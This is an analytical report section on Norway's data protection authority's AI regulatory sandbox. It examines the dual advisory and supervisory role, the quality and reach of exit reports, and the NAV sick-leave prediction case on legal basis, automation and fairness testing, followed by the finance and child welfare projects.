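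### Advising and supervising at the same time

Some of Datatilsynet's employees told Agenda Kaupang that case officers who normally carry out inspections could find it hard to adapt to the sandbox. Some lawyers did not want to give advice unless they were completely sure of it. Such caution is sensible when a decision can lead to a fine, but it makes guidance harder in the sandbox, which deliberately picks questions on which the law is unclear.

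DFØ saw the same caution across the authority and thought managers should accept that their staff will sometimes be wrong. It also wanted employees to be confident enough to give advice, but to word it so that it does not bind them in a later inspection. These aims are in tension, because advice that leaves the authority free to change its mind is often the vague kind that companies complain about.

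The Norwegian Privacy Commission, which reported to the government in 2022, was more worried about the companies and suggested that Datatilsynet organise itself so that nobody risks an inspection because of what they said while seeking guidance. People had told the commission that combining guidance and inspection was unfortunate, and it noted that private organisations felt the problem more than public ones. DFØ argued that a strict separation would waste scarce staff, deprive advisers of what inspectors learn, and leave inspectors with less understanding of the organisations they visit. In its view, employees only needed to be clear about which role they were in.

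DFØ's argument about staffing is strong for an authority of this size, but its evidence that the dual role causes little trouble is weaker. That evidence relies partly on Datatilsynet's employees, who saw no conflict, and on outside organisations that mostly wanted more guidance. Companies that avoid Datatilsynet would be less likely to be interviewed. A narrower rule, such as a ban on opening inspections based on what a participant has disclosed in the sandbox, could meet much of the commission's concern without splitting the authority. Datatilsynet has said it does not intend to use corrective measures during a project, but this only partly addresses the concern.

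Paul and Åm look at the conflict from inside the authority. They interviewed three officials between August and October 2024 and analysed annual reports, seminar transcripts, and the project plans and exit reports published up to February 2025. They found that the officials saw themselves as partners in finding solutions, as people who make vague GDPR rules concrete, and as learners. The study is good evidence of how the officials think, but it includes only three interviews, none of them with participants or with the people whose data the projects use.

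Paul and Åm worry most that partnership could weaken supervision. Officials who need participants to speak openly have a reason to tone down their public criticism, and they may lose some critical distance over time. Paul and Åm are also troubled that officials described data protection law as an obstacle to innovation. In NAV's project on predicting sick leave, Datatilsynet concluded that NAV lacked a sufficient legal basis for training its model, and one official spoke of approaching the ministry to get the law changed. In AVT, Datatilsynet advised the partners to use a pending amendment to the Education Act to create the legal basis they lacked.

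This last criticism is only partly convincing. Datatilsynet told NAV that the law did not allow the training, as a supervisor should. It also pointed out that such processing needs a clearer law, but this leaves the decision to parliament, and advising parliament and government on legislation is one of the authority's tasks under the GDPR. The criticism would be stronger if Datatilsynet campaigned for a participant's project and then had to supervise the result.

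Paul and Åm also report that Datatilsynet turns away projects that are clearly illegal or have little public value, as well as questions outside its remit. It accepted PrevBOT, the Norwegian Police University College's planned tool for detecting the grooming of children online, although one official saw that it could be used for mass surveillance. Datatilsynet found no legal basis for training PrevBOT on live chats, so the partnership evidently did not stop the authority from giving an unwelcome answer in that case.

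Advising arguably also makes Datatilsynet a better supervisor, because staff who have seen how a hospital or a bank builds an AI system know what to ask for in an inspection. Employees told Agenda Kaupang that the whole authority knew much more about AI than before and could speak more confidently about systems such as ChatGPT. Datatilsynet has also used lessons from the projects in its comments on proposed legislation. But when Paul and Åm asked about enforcement, the officials said they hoped the sandbox would improve it and gave no examples.

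One reason may be that Datatilsynet seldom sees what happens after a project ends. "When we're finished with a project, we're finished with the project," one official said. Another thought a later enforcement visit was fairly unlikely because the authority has the resources for only a few inspections. The officials were surprised that nothing seemed to have come of their advice in the NAV case, even though NAV is one of the most influential agencies in the country.

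## How exit reports are written and used

The exit report is the lasting record of a project for people outside it. Participants accept publication in return for free guidance, and the ministries saw publication as a safeguard against unfair competition. Datatilsynet's staff told Agenda Kaupang that unless the lessons reached other organisations, the authority would in practice only be offering free consultancy.

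Publishing exit reports removes only part of the advantage participants have over competitors. A participant can question Datatilsynet's lawyers for months and adjust its product as it learns, while a competitor gets a finished text, often much later, and has to work out how the conclusions apply to a slightly different product. Participants also get publicity, and several private companies told Agenda Kaupang that this was why they had been happy to appear in webinars and podcasts, which Datatilsynet did not require.

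Companies may worry that taking part will expose their business secrets. Agenda Kaupang describes no special procedure for protecting them, but Datatilsynet prepared a "contract/expectations document" when it set up the sandbox, which would be a natural place to agree on what stays confidential. Norway's Public Administration Act also forbids officials to reveal technical methods and business information that competitors could exploit. The conflict between openness and confidentiality is probably smaller than it sounds, because Datatilsynet can explain why a company needs consent without describing its source code. A start-up whose main asset is an idea may still lose something when Datatilsynet puts the project plan online.

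### From draft to podcast

When the draft is complete, Datatilsynet puts it through internal approval and consults the reference group, the outside bodies that also advise on admissions. Several participants complained to Agenda Kaupang that this took a long time, and Datatilsynet's staff agreed. Some care is understandable, because readers will take the report as the regulator's view of an unsettled question.

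Nobody has published figures for the approval stage alone, but the dates of whole projects give some idea. NAV's project started in late March 2021 and its report came out about ten months later, in January 2022, although the framework expected a stay of three to six months. Two other projects started in March 2023: PrevBOT and SALT, a system developed by the start-up Mobai and its partners to protect biometric data. Datatilsynet's English list of reports dates the PrevBOT report to March 2024 and the SALT report to January 2025, 22 months after the project started. The English dates can be later than the Norwegian ones, and the guidance itself took some of the time. Even so, 22 months is a long time for a competitor with the same question to wait.

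The English list of March 2026 also has no report on Age Labs' project, which was part of the first round. Agenda Kaupang counts the project as completed.

Datatilsynet has translated most of the reports into English. By April 2023 it had also made 14 podcast episodes about the sandbox, eight of them in a series called SandKasten. The podcast mostly reached 600 to 800 listeners. In 2025, according to its annual report, Datatilsynet published two exit reports with accompanying seminars and wrote articles for the press and its own blog. It also arranged a debate on data sharing in finance at Arendalsuka, Norway's annual political festival, so some findings from the joint finance sandbox became public months before the reports did.

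### What Datatilsynet told NAV

Datatilsynet's *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022) is worth reading closely because its answer was partly unwelcome and other public bodies have the same problem.

Before a period of sick leave passes 26 weeks, NAV must hold a meeting with the person on leave, the employer and whoever certified the leave, usually a doctor. The law makes an exception only if the meeting is obviously unnecessary. NAV has to decide as early as week 17, so its advisers must guess whether the person will have recovered by week 26. NAV believed its advisers called too many unnecessary meetings, and it had built a machine learning model to predict how long the leave would last. An adviser would see the prediction, three factors that pointed to a longer absence and three that pointed to a shorter one, and then decide whether to call a meeting. The tool was almost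 ready when NAV joined the sandbox, and NAV had already done thorough legal work, so the project was closer to a quality check than to joint development.

The parties discussed whether NAV had a legal basis, whether the model was fair, and how NAV should explain it.

On the first question, the GDPR lets a public body process personal data when necessary to exercise its official authority, but it also requires a basis in national law. The exception NAV relied on for health data requires one too. The statute need not describe the exact processing, but it must be clear enough for people to foresee how the authorities may use their data, and it should be clearer when the use is more intrusive. NAV pointed to its duty to hold the meetings, its general power to collect information, and the duty of every public body to investigate a case properly before deciding it.

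Datatilsynet assessed the use of the model and its development separately. When NAV uses the model, it processes a person's data to decide on that person's meeting, which is close to what advisers already do. NAV considered this necessary and proportionate, and Datatilsynet accepted that it could have a legal basis. To develop the model, however, NAV needed the records of many people who were no longer on sick leave, including diagnoses, earlier absences and free text from medical certificates. Datatilsynet thought that the ordinary meaning of the provisions did not cover this. It described the legal basis for development as doubtful but did not call the development unlawful.

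NAV may use the model only if it had a legal basis for developing it. Datatilsynet states this condition in the legal analysis but leaves it out of the conclusions at the front. Datatilsynet writes there that NAV has a legal basis for using AI as support and that the basis for development is uncertain. A manager who read only the first page could easily think that NAV was free to start using the tool it had built.

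There was also a risk that busy advisers would accept every prediction, making their decisions automatic in practice. The GDPR restricts decisions made without real human involvement if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Datatilsynet recommended training, understandable explanations and routines for detecting when advisers did this. NAV eventually wanted to automate completely the decision about whom to call to a meeting. Datatilsynet thought a fully automated summons might fall under the GDPR restriction, because the person has to attend and can in the worst case lose sickness benefit. It thought an automated decision not to summon someone might be permissible, because that person can still ask for a meeting, provided that people can really use that right.

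### Testing for discrimination with less data

NAV had developed methods for checking whether the model's results differed unfairly between groups, such as those based on sex, age or diagnosis. NAV regarded a missed meeting as a worse error than an unnecessary one, which fits a statute that makes the meeting the default. But equal accuracy across groups would not guarantee fairness, because the length of an absence does not always show whether a meeting is needed. Datatilsynet gave the example of pregnant women, some of whom may be absent for a long time even though a meeting would obviously be pointless.

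As with the heart failure tool at Ahus, such tests require data on who belongs to which group. If the model already uses a person's age, NAV can check its results by age without collecting anything new. Datatilsynet also mentioned people with drug problems, people who care for others and people with low economic status as groups worth including. If the model does not use such information, NAV would have to add it for the test, which would require a new assessment of whether the processing is lawful. People on sick leave could also reasonably expect NAV not to bring in information unrelated to the meeting.

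The legal requirement to process data fairly is therefore in tension here with the requirement to collect no more data than necessary. Datatilsynet suggested that anonymised or synthetic data might help, but the project did not examine this in depth, and the authority conceded that there may be no fully satisfactory answer. The discussion still helps developers, who can at least begin with the groups already in the data and leave the harder cases for a separate legal assessment.

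Human advisers also discriminate, but nobody has a figure for how much. If NAV measured a model's discrimination, it would have to decide what to do about the result. The Norwegian equality and anti-discrimination act is hardly suited to setting an acceptable percentage.

Datatilsynet ended by asking for legislation. It said that NAV would need a clear statutory basis to develop the model further, and that the consultation before a new law would give the use of AI in public administration a democratic footing. There is little documentation of what NAV did next, though the officials had the impression that nothing had come of their advice. One participant told Agenda Kaupang that the law did not sufficiently cover its algorithm and that the sandbox had made the need for new rules clearer within the organisation. Agenda Kaupang does not name the participant. It could well be NAV, but Helse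 Bergen had a similar project.

### Too shallow for developers, too few sources for lawyers

Agenda Kaupang had a technologist and a lawyer review the exit reports available by spring 2023. The technologist found that the quality varied considerably. Some reports gave solid advice on what to consider when developing AI, while others were superficial and hard to apply elsewhere. The lawyer's criticism was that Datatilsynet seldom referred to earlier decisions or to guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which made it hard for readers to see how its assessments fitted with existing practice.

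The NAV report confirms much of this. Developers will not find the type of model, its error rate or the results of NAV's fairness tests in it. Datatilsynet cites European guidelines on automated decisions and on data protection by design, but mentions case law only in general terms. It names no judgment even on the question where another agency's lawyer would most want one, which is how clear a statute must be before a public body can train a model on health data.

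Datatilsynet told the consultants that the exit reports were not meant to be its main way of spreading professional knowledge. In January 2023, while the evaluation was under way, it had published a different kind of report, which combined the main legal requirements for transparency in AI with examples from three sandbox projects and a checklist. Datatilsynet explained that it had spent the first two years collecting cases and could now draw lessons across them. Agenda Kaupang liked the report and wanted more like it, along with a register of recurring topics and possibly separate versions of exit reports for different readers.

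Three years after the transparency report, Datatilsynet's English list still contained no second report across projects. The legal basis for training or using a model would be a good subject for one. Doubts about it came up in the projects on NAV, DAM, AVT and PrevBOT, and a public body that wants a general answer currently has to piece it together from several reports.

The other weakness was reach, which Datatilsynet did little to measure. It had published 31 news items on its website and 22 newsletters by March 2023, but nobody could check the outside experts' impression that its output mostly reached "the congregation". One expert who worked in the field and followed Datatilsynet had still not seen enough of the results. Several experts thought that the sandbox was missing university researchers and students, who could have carried its lessons into their later jobs. Agenda Kaupang recommended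 testing the reports on readers and measuring the effect of publicity as well as the amount.

When Datatilsynet shortened its exit reports in 2025, it also allowed more variation in how it presents what it has learned and began to use more examples and answers from the sandbox in the general guidance on its website. This could reach more readers, since a company with a question about consent is more likely to look up consent than to read about somebody else's project. However, shorter reports do little for technologists and lawyers unless Datatilsynet publishes the detail elsewhere. It is still hard to tell whether the changes work, because the annual report's chapter on the sandbox lists activities but gives no readership figures.

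### The finance reports of February 2026

Datatilsynet and Finanstilsynet released the four reports from their joint sandbox a year after admitting the projects. The report on payment fraud discusses whether the rules need to change, and another covers data from BankID, Norway's widely used electronic ID. In a third, Eika Gruppen and KPMG conclude that the current rules give banks limited scope to share data to combat money laundering.

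The fourth deals with Finans Norge Forsikringsdrift's planned channel for tips about insurance fraud. According to Datatilsynet's English summary of the project, *Reporting channel for insurance fraud*, the organisation would itself be responsible for the data when it receives, prepares and passes on tips to insurers or the police. It would need consent from informants who give their names. For data about the person they report, it might rely on legitimate interest, a GDPR ground that requires an organisation to weigh its needs against the individual's. It would have to inform the public about the channel, but could sometimes keep a tip from the suspect if disclosing it would seriously hinder the exposure of fraud.

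Finans Norge Forsikringsdrift wrote the report and made the legal assessments itself, under guidance from the two authorities. This saves Datatilsynet work and could shorten approval, since the authority does not have to endorse every sentence. It also affects how far others can rely on the report. An industry body has an interest in concluding that its channel would be lawful, and people wrongly accused by an informant, who have the most to lose, were not represented. Datatilsynet partly makes up for this with its own summary of the findings, but the summary is cautiously worded and the full report is available only in Norwegian. A reader who needs to know exactly what Datatilsynet agrees with would have to ask it.

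The link between sandbox projects and legislation is clearest in finance. Datatilsynet used its experience from the insurance project when it responded to the Ministry of Finance's consultation on changes to the Financial Institutions Act, which imposes confidentiality on insurers and banks. Finanstilsynet used the same experience in its consultation draft. The two authorities also held several meetings in 2025 about Finanstilsynet's proposals on information sharing against economic crime and on access to the population register.

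This is good evidence that the sandbox influenced a proposal, but not that it changed the law. It is weaker evidence that the reports themselves are valuable, because Finanstilsynet had sat in on the projects and would have known about the problems without a written report. The published reports matter more to people who did not take part, such as members of parliament or consumer groups who want to judge whether the proposed change is justified.

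### A "green light" for AI in child welfare

In October 2026, the newspaper Kommunal Rapport reported Datatilsynet's conclusion that the municipalities of Kongsvinger, Stange and Ringsaker can use AI in their child welfare services (Blom, 2026, *Historisk KI-gjennomgang*). The newspaper called the review "historic", and the headline called the conclusion a green light. Erlend Methi, Datatilsynet's legal director, hoped the report would be useful to other municipalities considering AI.

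The three municipalities were already working together on AI. AI in Case Processing's *Modernising case processing with AI* describes their joint project with the IT company Indigo IKT and the supplier Intric AB to make municipal casework more efficient. The municipalities spent April 2024 to March 2025 on procurement and June to October 2025 mapping their processes before starting pilots. The child welfare review probably grew out of this work. The review also looks like a sandbox project because it has named participants and a report meant for others, but it is unconfirmed whether it was formally part of the sandbox.

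Sandbox conclusions are only advice, although "green light" suggests a permit. According to *NAV*, Datatilsynet's English summary of the NAV project, they do not amount to prior approval. Much the same would apply if the child welfare project took place outside the sandbox, because the GDPR has no general licensing scheme for AI tools.

The NAV case also shows why the conditions matter more than the headline, because its favourable first line about using the model depended on a doubtful answer about developing it. In child welfare, a tool that drafts a meeting summary raises different questions from one that estimates the risk to a child. A municipality that copies the conclusion without checking which use Datatilsynet assessed could make a serious mistake, since child welfare files contain sensitive information about children and about parents who may be in conflict with the service. Still,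 the headline probably made more municipalities aware of the report than a careful one would have.

### What happened outside the projects

The other evidence that the sandbox has influenced law is weaker. One participant told Agenda Kaupang that Datatilsynet had later used the participant's project when commenting on a regulation. An outside expert knew of a project that had stopped because of rules under another ministry, and suggested involving the responsible body from the start and sending it the finished report. This seems sensible and inexpensive. The finance projects come close to this approach, since Finanstilsynet helped run them and was also drafting proposals for new rules.

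There is even less evidence about organisations that never took part. Participants could name concrete benefits. One said that settling the principles of transparency had allowed it to develop AI decision support in many areas, and another said it now knew its risks well enough to launch and market its product. For non-participants, the consultants had to rely mostly on the impressions of experts and participants, and on one organisation that could have joined but did not. Officials in the funding ministries were unsure how much others gained. The government still expects a wider benefit, and Regjeringen's *2026 tildelingsbrev datatilsynet* (2026), the allocation letter, links the sandbox's lessons to the aim of helping as many as possible.

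Interest from other regulators is easier to document. In 2025 Datatilsynet presented its sandbox and the planned AI Act sandbox to Latvian officials and the Croatian data protection authority, among others, and it exchanged experience with the team that runs Sweden's sandbox. They wanted to know how to run such a scheme, but no one has yet documented a case of a Norwegian hospital or start-up changing its AI system after reading an exit report.
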